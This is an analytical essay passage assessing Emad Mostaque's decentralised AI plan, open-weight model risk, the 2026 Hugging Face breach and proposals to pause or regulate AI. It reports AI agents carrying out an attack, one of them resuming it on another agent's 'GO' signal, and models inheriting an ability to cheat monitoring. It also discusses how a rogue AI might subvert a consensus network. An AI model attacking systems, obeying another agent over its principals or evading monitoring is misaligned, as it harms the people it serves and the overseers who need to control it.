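SAGE, the planned policy adviser, would keep governments up to date on AI. Mostaque told Shapira that expert reports on what AI can do, such as those Yoshua Bengio leads, take six months, and that the information needs to be live.

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) makes a stronger case for this kind of tool, arguing that some uses of AI could help humanity anticipate dangers and cooperate on them. One of its examples is automated negotiation, which could help companies and nations find and commit to alternatives to racing. For instance, two governments might both prefer a joint slowdown but be afraid to reveal how much they would concede. An AI that both trusted could learn each side's limits in confidence and propose a deal.

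Whether that works depends on why they are racing. If each would stop provided the other did, they lack information and trust, and a good adviser could supply some of both. But better advice just helps them race faster if each would rather race whatever the other does. Mostaque seems to expect this. He told Shapira that once an AI crosses a certain threshold of ability, governments will think, "We must have that capability first". Governments would learn from SAGE that the threshold had been crossed.

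Advice could also change what governments want. A leader who believed the race had a 50% chance of killing everyone would have little reason to want to win it. But an honest adviser would also have to report that the typical AI researcher puts the chance at 5%.

If every government consulted the same system, one error would reach all of them at once, just as a bad firmware upgrade would reach all of Mostaque's billion robots. Publishing the code makes errors easier to find, but it also lets an attacker test inputs on a private copy until they find ones that produce the advice they want.

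### An agent for every person

Mostaque calls the personal agent "your window to the world" and hopes it can block some of the harm from other AIs. It could check messages before its owner reads them, and warn that a voice on the phone is synthetic or that an investment doesn't exist. To manipulate a whole country, an AI would then have to fool the agents as well as the people. This protection is probably the most useful part of the plan in everyday life, because fraud and manipulation already happen.

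An agent can't protect its owner from an attack that doesn't come through a screen, such as one that releases a new virus or shuts down the power grid.

Agents are also easy to fool. In the Hugging Face breach, one of OpenAI's agents had decided against continuing an attack, but resumed it because another agent posted "GO". A personal agent would have its owner's wallet and private information, and it would deal with strangers' agents all day. If a million people used the same model, a trick that worked on one agent might work on all of them.

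The agent's owner may also rely on the companies the plan is meant to counterbalance. Intelligent Internet's *II-Agent Beta Now Open* lists a connection to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, among its features. Anyone who runs II-Agent on an OpenAI model has little protection if that model goes wrong.

### Better data, better behaviour?

Mostaque wants to record the morality, culture and law of every country in open datasets. Models learn from their training text, so he hopes good text will lead to good behaviour, including in models his company didn't build.

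There is some evidence for this. Anthropic's older Claude models misbehaved less after training on documents about the company's constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. Removing harmful examples from the training data also helps. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, it can be ten times more effective than defences added afterwards at preventing people from retraining a model for harm. Developers can remove only what they know is there, so the public record of all training data that Mostaque insists on would be useful.

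Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that even if filtering keeps a model from learning something dangerous, the model can still use it if somebody supplies it later, for example through a web search. They also report that filtering doesn't make models worse at unrelated tasks. But medicine is related to the biology of dangerous viruses, so a medical model like Mostaque's may be one of the hardest to filter without making it less useful.

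The bigger difficulty is that models already have a lot of information about ethics. The agent that obeyed "GO" had written in its reasoning that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure. More text explaining why such harm is wrong might have made it more likely to refuse, but it already had the information.

The data might also improve models other than the ones Mostaque considers most dangerous. When Shapira said that the top models' training data was already good enough, Mostaque agreed about general-purpose AI, but said he wanted local data for AIs that teach children or look after people's health. Yet on Into the Impossible he called generalist models "the real danger". His datasets would make those models safer only if the companies that train them chose to use the data.

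Mostaque said on the same podcast that he would like to see AIs become calmer, more grounded, even Buddhist when left alone, but that over the past year he had seen somewhat the opposite. Roman Yampolskiy answered that such calm wouldn't reassure him, because a system that is enlightened today can still turn on people after it learns from new data or improves itself.

### Buying influence

Mostaque hopes that the Champions' orders could change how OpenAI and Anthropic behave "a bit", and added, "Who knows?"

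Large customers do get concessions. A group that bought AI for thirty countries could refuse a new model until independent testers had examined it. The threat would be believable if the Champions could switch to open models. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) similarly advises governments to widen their choice of suppliers, for example by embracing open-source AI, while keeping access to the most advanced models.

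At Mostaque's own estimate of $20 a person each year, the Champions would spend $160 billion a year to supply eight billion people, enough to matter to any company. But he expects the price to fall a hundredfold within a year, which would leave $1.6 billion to divide among several suppliers. Unless people use far more AI as it gets cheaper, the Champions would lose most of their influence just as the models became more capable.

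A Champion can also come to depend on the AI labs. Meinhardt and colleagues find that most products sold to governments as "sovereign" AI are built on foreign technology. A Champion whose hospitals rely on Claude can't easily stop buying it, and every payment helps Anthropic train the next model.

### The rocket with a bomb inside

Shapira objected that even if all of this worked and produced a transparent, democratic and well-behaved network, the underlying AI would still be "one command away from going rogue". He compared it to a rocket that runs on nuclear explosions, which flies well as long as nothing leaks. Any AI strong enough to protect humanity from a superintelligence would also be strong enough to be dangerous.

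Mostaque replied by comparing his network to Bitcoin. Disrupting Bitcoin takes roughly as much computing power as its whole network has. He argued that if enough people's agents and governments' advisers ran on his own network, a rogue AI would probably have to overcome that network's computing power before it could do lasting damage.

This is true of Bitcoin's ledger. Computers called miners compete to solve puzzles, and the version of the ledger with the most work behind it counts as the real one. Anyone who wants to rewrite recent payments has to do more work than all the honest miners together.

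But the Bitcoin comparison doesn't fit Mostaque's whitepaper, which replaces the puzzles with a vote among Champions, weighted by stake (the deposit each Champion locks up). If their deposits are equal, a Champion with a million chips has no more votes than one with a thousand.

If twelve Champions hold equal stakes, eight must sign each block. Any two groups of eight share at least four members, because 8 + 8 − 12 = 4. If even one of those four is honest, it won't sign two conflicting blocks. If all four are dishonest, they can sign one block with half of the honest Champions and a conflicting block with the other half, which gives the ledger two histories.

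The guarantee also lapses if four Champions go offline, regardless of how many computers anyone has. The remaining eight would then all have to sign every block, so one more failure would stop the ledger.

Adding Champions helps somewhat. With 193 of them, one for each member of the United Nations, a rogue AI would have to corrupt 65 to void the guarantee. However, it might not have to corrupt them one at a time. Under the whitepaper's plan, the Champions' software starts as a modified copy of Bitcoin's, so a single undiscovered flaw could affect every Champion running it.

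Mostaque also assumes in the whitepaper that Champions value their deposits and licences more than what they could gain by cheating, and that nobody can break the network's cryptography. These assumptions are normal when the attackers are human, but much less safe against an AI that is better than people at persuasion, making money and mathematics.

The whitepaper lists five threats: attackers who delay messages, dishonest Champions, poisoned data, tampered models, and cloud providers that fail or withdraw their service. It doesn't list a rogue superintelligence. Mostaque writes that the network isn't meant to "settle every alignment debate". That is a reasonable limit for a payment system, but it means he shouldn't present the system's security as protection against superintelligence.

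An AI could also cause harm without attacking the ledger. Thieves took hundreds of thousands of bitcoins from the exchange Mt. Gox, which collapsed in 2014, without overpowering Bitcoin's network. Similarly, an AI could kill people by releasing a virus or shutting down power stations, even if the Champions kept signing blocks correctly.

### Safety in numbers

Mostaque may have had a more general idea in mind than the ledger. He asked Shapira which would be more robust, "a human colossus" of people and AIs working together or a single AI that copies itself. On this reading, the network would protect people because millions of agents would be watching for threats and could fight back.

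The colossus could still have less computing power than an attacker. Mostaque estimates that the public sector has less than 1% of the world's graphics chips, so an attacker that seized 2% would have more. He also thinks that genius is the shortest path from A to B and takes very little energy. If so, a superintelligence could beat a far larger network by finding a better path.

Variety would be a better defence than size. Mostaque wants the agents to be "a bit different" from one another internally, which could matter a lot. Suppose a trick has an even chance of working on any given model. If ten models fail independently, it would work on all of them about once in a thousand attempts. But if all ten are versions of the same original, it might work on all of them half the time. Tse and colleagues warn about this problem because a few open models now underlie a large share of applications.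 Intelligent Internet's own published models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.

Shapira reminded Mostaque that he had already agreed AI would be vastly more capable than humans. Mostaque then suggested that an AI trained openly on morality might reach that level first. That would require his side to reach superintelligence before its competitors, though he has a staff of about 18 and builds on other companies' models. He said there was "not much you can do about" AIs that others build.

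He more or less conceded the point about the rocket. "You can still get the extinction," he said, but he added that there is currently nothing on the other side. That is a fair reason to build something, but it doesn't show that Intelligent Internet would help.

Shapira compared Mostaque to Elon Musk, who also responded to his fear of AI by building one. Mostaque admitted that his own AI "could go rogue", but thought transparency made this less likely. He also described it as satisficing, meaning it aims for a good enough result instead of the best possible one. This is a sensible precaution, because an AI trying to make the perfect tax system has more reason to seize resources than one that stops once the tax forms are correct.

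When Yampolskiy asked whether the products were general superintelligences or narrow tools, Mostaque said, "They're narrow tools." Yampolskiy answered, "God bless you." A medical model fits that description, but II-Agent does not. Mostaque had called it a "general purpose agent" in the Doom Debates interview, and it can run on some of the most capable commercial models.

The plan could even add to the danger, because Mostaque thinks an AI-run network with its own money could become as powerful as a billionaire, and the plan resembles such a network. A human would have to sign each change to the rules, but people tend to approve what a reliable system recommends, so this check would weaken the longer the agents got things right.

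### Should someone who expects doom give models away?

On *Into the Impossible*, Yampolskiy criticized Mostaque's support for open models, saying it made very little sense to put the chance of doom at 50% and then "give every psychopath access to the cutting-edge intelligence weapon".

Yampolskiy accepts the usual defence of open software, that many people can inspect it and fix its faults, for something like a printer driver but not for an agent that nobody understands or controls. He argues that more copies of such an agent only create more ways for it to go wrong.

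"I think I would agree with that, actually," Mostaque replied, "but then on the flip side, it's coming anyway." He added that a Qwen model isn't superintelligence by itself, and that people need capable models to defend themselves. When asked whether he would rather stop all training of the most advanced models or release them all to the public, he chose to stop training.

He therefore agrees that spreading powerful models is dangerous, but he doesn't think holding his own back would prevent it. This is a decent answer for his present company, because its models are small and derive from ones Alibaba had already published. Withdrawing them would hardly hinder a terrorist. The risk added by releasing a model, which researchers call its marginal risk, is probably close to zero for II-Medical.

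But every developer can say the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk can add up over many releases, even when each one looks acceptable. If each of twenty releases raises the risk by 5%, the risk ends up more than two and a half times as high as it started.

The argument that "it's coming anyway" also leaves out timing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open models only several months behind the best closed ones, but those months can be valuable. If a closed model turns out to be good at finding security holes in banking software, banks can repair them before everyone has a similar model.

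Mostaque would probably answer that the worst actors aren't waiting, since he assumes hostile states already have the best models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights as of December 2025. He may still be right, because a state that stole weights would keep the theft secret.

### Hugging Face and the Chinese model

Mostaque's best example for the defence is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. He told Yampolskiy that the company had defended itself with GLM, an open-weight Chinese model, because the hacking abilities of the leading American models were restricted.

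Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms most of this. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attackers' logs with leading models over the internet. The requests contained real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked them because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers. The model helped to reconstruct what had happened, find out which passwords the attackers had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The work took hours instead of days, and it didn't send any stolen passwords outside the company.

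The example is slightly weaker than Mostaque made it sound, because the company's monitoring had already detected the attack. GLM's documented use was to investigate it, which probably made the clean-up faster and more thorough.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, draws the same lesson as Mostaque. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes him as saying that attackers don't respect guardrails and that open source is the fastest way to give defenders equal abilities. Delangue's business depends on open models, but Lukasz Olejnik, a visiting researcher at King's College London, made a similar point in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026). He said that rules restricting honest defenders put them at a disadvantage when attackers can get capable models elsewhere.

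Hugging Face drew a more cautious conclusion. It advised companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, and added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Another solution is for suppliers to give unrestricted models to defenders whose identity they have checked. OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme after the breach. Joining earlier would have solved the problem of refusals, but Hugging Face would still have had to send its passwords to an outsider during the attack. These programmes would also miss small firms that have never heard of them.

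Z.ai, which makes GLM, has itself moved some way towards controlled access. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, report that the company let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 first because the model could be misused. They say it then offered the model over the internet, and published the weights only after safety evaluations.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's own closed models, so open weights didn't cause the attack. Keeping the models closed didn't prevent it, but it did let OpenAI shut the agents down. Nobody could have done that centrally if a thousand strangers had been running them on their own computers.

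### What research says about open weights

Researchers agree that people can easily remove an open model's safeguards. A 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* reports that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse techniques meant to make models resist misuse. Tse and colleagues cite attacks in which as few as ten unrelated examples were enough to defeat methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says that releasing an open-weight model cannot be undone.

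Open models also have benefits. Outside researchers can study their insides, hospitals can keep patient data on their own machines, and poorer countries can adapt models they could never afford to train. The 2026 Singapore Consensus warns that some closed models could concentrate large amounts of power, a risk that worries Mostaque.

It is much less clear how much danger open release adds, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats this as an unanswered question. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model in OpenAI's August 2025 test of practical knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI released it anyway, after reporting that even versions it had deliberately retrained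 for harm stayed below its threshold for high risk.

Tse and colleagues quote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as saying that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk, but they omit that the original sentence applies only to "models that are not capable enough to be dangerous". Their framework is about the most capable open models, which are the least likely to meet that condition. The omission is unfortunate because Z.ai, which publishes such models, helped to write the framework.

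Their most important claim for Mostaque is that there is "no substantial evidence" that open release makes loss of control more likely than closed release does. His scenario involves an AI acting on its own, while most of the research on open weights is about people misusing AI. If the claim is right, he can give models away without making the outcome he fears more likely.

Perhaps nobody has looked hard enough. Tse and colleagues themselves report that ordinary, well-meant retraining can damage a model's safety training, and that flaws in a model, such as an ability to cheat monitoring, spread to everything built on it. Either could make an AI harder to control, as could leaving out the instructions and software that restrain a model in a product like ChatGPT.

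It probably depends on the type of threat. Hugging Face could fix the vulnerability in its systems and replace its passwords within days, so open models that help defenders may well reduce the harm from hacking. A country can't protect its citizens against a new virus that quickly. A biological attacker may also need to succeed only once, so an open model that helps attackers and defenders equally could still make things worse.

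Mostaque could therefore defend publishing small models for medicine, schools and government offices, as long as he left out knowledge that is useful mainly for weapons and opposed the open release of the most capable models. His decision to stop advanced training suggests he is already close to this view. But he hasn't said how capable his own models would have to be before he stopped publishing them.

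### Does it matter that he is selling the remedy?

Mostaque would gain if people adopted his plan. It includes a currency and shares in the Champions, and he told Shapira he wanted "something for people to invest in, to trade". He considers most cryptocurrency "crap" but hopes to draw on the money in it. At the end of the interview, he promised announcements about how listeners could own part of the AI in their community.

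That is a reason to check his factual claims, such as the dozens of governments he says have lined up for SAGE, but not to reject his arguments, which anyone can test without trusting him. The Bitcoin comparison would fail even if a charity had proposed it, and personal agents would still be useful against fraud even if supplying them made him a billionaire.

Almost everyone else in the debate over open weights also has an interest in the outcome. Delangue hosts open models and Z.ai publishes them. OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their money from closed models and would benefit from limits on free competitors. Ignoring everyone with an interest would exclude most of the people who have built these systems or defended a company against them.

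Mostaque's incentives matter more for decisions that outsiders can't check. If a safety problem appeared shortly before the coin went on sale, he would have to choose between delaying the sale and keeping quiet. He could make that choice easier to trust by publishing how many coins he and his company would hold, and by giving someone with no coins the power to stop the launch.

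## Is it too late to pause or regulate AI?

Mostaque thinks it probably is. Near the end of the April interview, Shapira described a treaty that would give the world an off button for AI, which countries could agree to press now or later. Mostaque said it would be valuable, but added, "I think it's probably too late, to be honest."

One of Mostaque's reasons is that he expects no government to stop while the others carry on: "No one's gonna do it." His other reasons are that anyone can copy a model and that a dangerous one may need little computing power.

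He also told Shapira that "regulation will not stop them", referring to single AIs that copy themselves. But he thought milder rules might still help, such as one that makes developers disclose their training data.

### From the 2023 letter to "too late"

Mostaque and the others who signed the 2023 pause letter called for a six-month halt to training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. They wanted the halt to be verifiable and to include all the key developers, and they wanted governments to impose it if the labs didn't act quickly. The labs kept training more powerful systems, and no government imposed the halt.

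Mostaque still prefers stopping advanced training to releasing every model, but he has changed his mind about how much a pause could achieve. In 2023 only a handful of companies could train a model stronger than GPT-4, so an agreement among them would have covered nearly everyone who mattered. In April 2026 he told Shapira that "the days of big training runs probably have a year left". If he is right, there will soon be no big training runs for a treaty to ban.

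### What the treaty would ban

Shapira was describing an idea from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI could kill everyone. Four MIRI researchers drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would limit the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

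| Operations used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Under 10^22 | no approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | only with approved methods, and with written permission from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Over 10^24 | banned |
| Over 10^23, to retrain a model that already exists | banned |

Officials could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, and people could keep using the AI they already have.

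The treaty is much stricter than the letter Mostaque signed. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, twenty times the treaty's ceiling. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 and would also have been illegal to train.

The treaty would also ban research into better training methods. MIRI's team dislikes this ban but considers it necessary, because the number of operations developers need to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. On that trend, 10^24 operations in December 2026 achieve about what 4 × 10^24 did in August 2025, so a model trained at the treaty's ceiling could already roughly match DeepSeek-R1.

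The United States and China would run the system together, and each could veto any decision. The team expects most other countries to follow them. Those that refused would lose access to AI chips and might face sanctions. Members could go further and disrupt a project heading for superintelligence.

### How inspectors would check

Nobody could keep more computing power outside a monitored building than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Countries would have 120 days to move larger clusters into declared sites and register them. Inspectors would have physical access to those sites, and intelligence agencies would look for hidden clusters through sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers.

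MIRI's team thinks this is practical because advanced AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and few companies can make them. Most come from Taiwan, which can't easily sign a treaty alongside China. But the team says Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and could accept chip inspections in the same way.

The limit of 16 chips is low enough that someone with a small hidden cluster could break the ban only very slowly. At full speed, 16 chips perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so 10^22 operations take a week and 10^24 take two years.

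### Training a model and running one

Mostaque contrasts a nuclear weapon, which needs a supply chain, with an AI model, which is a file. But this compares making a bomb with copying a model. Making a model also needs a supply chain, which the treaty would control.

His favourite example shows the difference. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model he praised to Shapira fits on a gaming graphics card. Training takes roughly six operations for every parameter and every token of text. Alibaba reported using 36 trillion tokens for its earlier Qwen3 family, and if this model had as many, its training took

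6 × 27 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 5.8 × 10^24 operations.

That is almost six times the treaty's ceiling, and 16 H100s would need nearly twelve years to complete the training. So a model small enough to run anywhere can still take far too much compute to train in secret.

Mostaque could reply that somebody has already trained a dangerous model. He told Shapira that once such models have persistent memory and work together, that's "all you need to have for takeoff." The treaty would do little about this because, as MIRI's team accepts, nobody can stop people from using open weights that are already public. The team wants development to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model. After that, governments would have to control who runs AI as well as who trains it, which would be far more intrusive.

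The technical dispute therefore comes down to whether a model that could wipe out humanity already exists. METR's October review attributed the low risk mainly to limited capabilities, which suggests that no such model exists yet and favours MIRI's position for now.

Mostaque's case grows stronger over time, though, if research continues. At a threefold improvement each year, a result that takes 16 chips two years today would take them nine days in four years' time. Even according to the proposal, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and a new kind of AI needing far fewer chips could defeat the scheme.

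That makes the research ban essential, but it is also the hardest part to enforce. MIRI's team would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. This argument was stronger in 2025, before AI did so much of the research itself. Inspectors can't interview Claude as they would a human researcher, although they could monitor the chips that a large team of AI agents needs.

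### The AI companies ask to slow down

The political half of Mostaque's argument was first seriously tested on 12 September 2026, when Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Musk, who owns xAI, quickly said they agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

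Amodei's two reasons were that AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of agents might do. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

His plan has three steps:

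1. Each company lets outside evaluators, such as METR, work inside it with nearly the access of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Evaluators can discover that a company is breaking its promises, but they don't slow anything down. The second step needs government help, since competition law can make it illegal for rivals to agree to hold back their products. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so even the full plan is not the pause that Mostaque said nobody would agree to.

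Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 "made little sense back then", because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Mostaque supported a pause in 2023 but had given up on one by the time Amodei wanted to slow down.

Some critics doubt that the companies should be in charge of this. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's own company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A speed limit written by the leading companies could keep them in the lead. Ronacher objects that METR has close ties to both Anthropic and OpenAI, and would rather see powerful models released openly than have a few American companies decide who may use them. These objections are strongest against the second step, because the first mostly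 exposes Anthropic to scrutiny, though independent evaluators would be more convincing if the company didn't choose them.

On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and supervision by company boards, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

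Amodei went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposes a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own development. But he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Mostaque also thinks a pause won't happen, but unlike Amodei, he thinks it should.

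Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop, thinks both men give up too early. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then a determined attempt to negotiate. Mostaque predicts that China would refuse, but nobody has made the offer yet. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume their research, but as slowly as they could without losing. The United States would lose some time but only part of its lead.

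### What the US government did

The American government intervened more in 2026 than Mostaque's "too late" suggests. An executive order in June asked companies to give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) explains that compliance is officially voluntary and that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

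The withdrawal kept Anthropic's best models from customers for 19 days. It didn't stop the company from training new ones, and by November Anthropic had released a newer version, Claude Fable 5.2. The withdrawal worked only because the models ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. Mostaque is right that nobody can recall published weights.

Outsiders also can't tell what the government checks for. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that the government was still keeping the details of its testing framework secret in early November. It may be testing for dangers to everyone, or mainly for abilities it doesn't want other countries to have.

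The third measure, a rule that took effect on 19 November, requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese labs had been using Nvidia chips abroad that they couldn't import. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources as saying that Moonshot, one of China's leading labs, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access completely.

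The reported delay is awkward for Mostaque, because losing the use of large computers abroad wouldn't set Moonshot back so much if small ones were enough to build the best models. The report rests on anonymous sources and a forecast, but it supports MIRI's view that whoever controls the chips can slow down training.

However, the rule restrains only one side. It doesn't limit how much American companies may train, and it can't recall the open models Chinese labs have already published. The rule fits Mostaque's prediction that governments would want powerful AI first.

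### What China agreed to

China didn't agree to any limit on training. At a summit in Washington in September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November (White House announcement, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Both governments confirmed the channel, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

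A hotline could still matter if a swarm of agents escaped from one country's labs into the other's hospitals or power stations. MIRI's researchers also think a treaty would have to begin with similar small steps, which build trust before anybody accepts inspections. Amodei welcomed the hotline, but it doesn't let either country check what the other is training. In a passage Ronacher quotes, Amodei says an agreement must either have "ironclad verifiability" or be so limited that cheating wouldn't decide a war.

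China may not be the main obstacle to pausing or regulating AI. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said AI must develop under human control. Xi gave up nothing by saying this, so it is only slight evidence that he would accept inspectors.

No international body is involved in any of these measures. The United Nations created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but it assesses evidence and can't restrict anyone. A binding European Union law requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of models that take more than 10^25 operations to train, ten times MIRI's ceiling, but it doesn't forbid training such models.

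### Delaying a release or stopping a race

The measures differ enormously in how much time they would provide.

| Measure | Time |
|---|---|
| Withdrawal of Anthropic's models | 19 days |
| Government access before release | up to 30 days |
| Pause by the United States alone, as MIRI estimates | about 6 months |
| Slowdown that Amodei thinks would help greatly | 1 to 2 years |
| Pause by the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, as MIRI estimates | about 2 years |
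| Slowdown that Lifland thinks is necessary | many years |
| MIRI's treaty | possibly decades |

Only the first two have happened, or at least begun, and both delay the sale of a model after its developer has built it. OpenAI never meant to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack, so a check before release wouldn't have prevented the attack.

Mostaque's prediction that nobody will agree to a pause has held up so far. The events of 2026 mainly show that one government can delay a release, not yet that governments can stop a race. Those events do weaken his technical argument, because if a chip rule really slowed Moonshot, governments can still intervene in large training runs. Governments could intervene for safety, but the United States did so in November to stay ahead.

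Staying ahead of China might make a slowdown easier. If Chinese labs took twice as long to catch up, American companies could pause for about a year instead of six months without losing their lead. The extra time would help only if they used it to slow down, and no law requires them to. Amodei's speed limit would be the first serious restriction on American training, but in early December it was still just his proposal.

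Mostaque's plan also depends on government cooperation, and it would start with twelve Champions, whereas MIRI's treaty could start with two countries. Governments may find his plan easier to accept because it offers them free AI and doesn't ask them to give anything up, but that also means it wouldn't stop them from racing.
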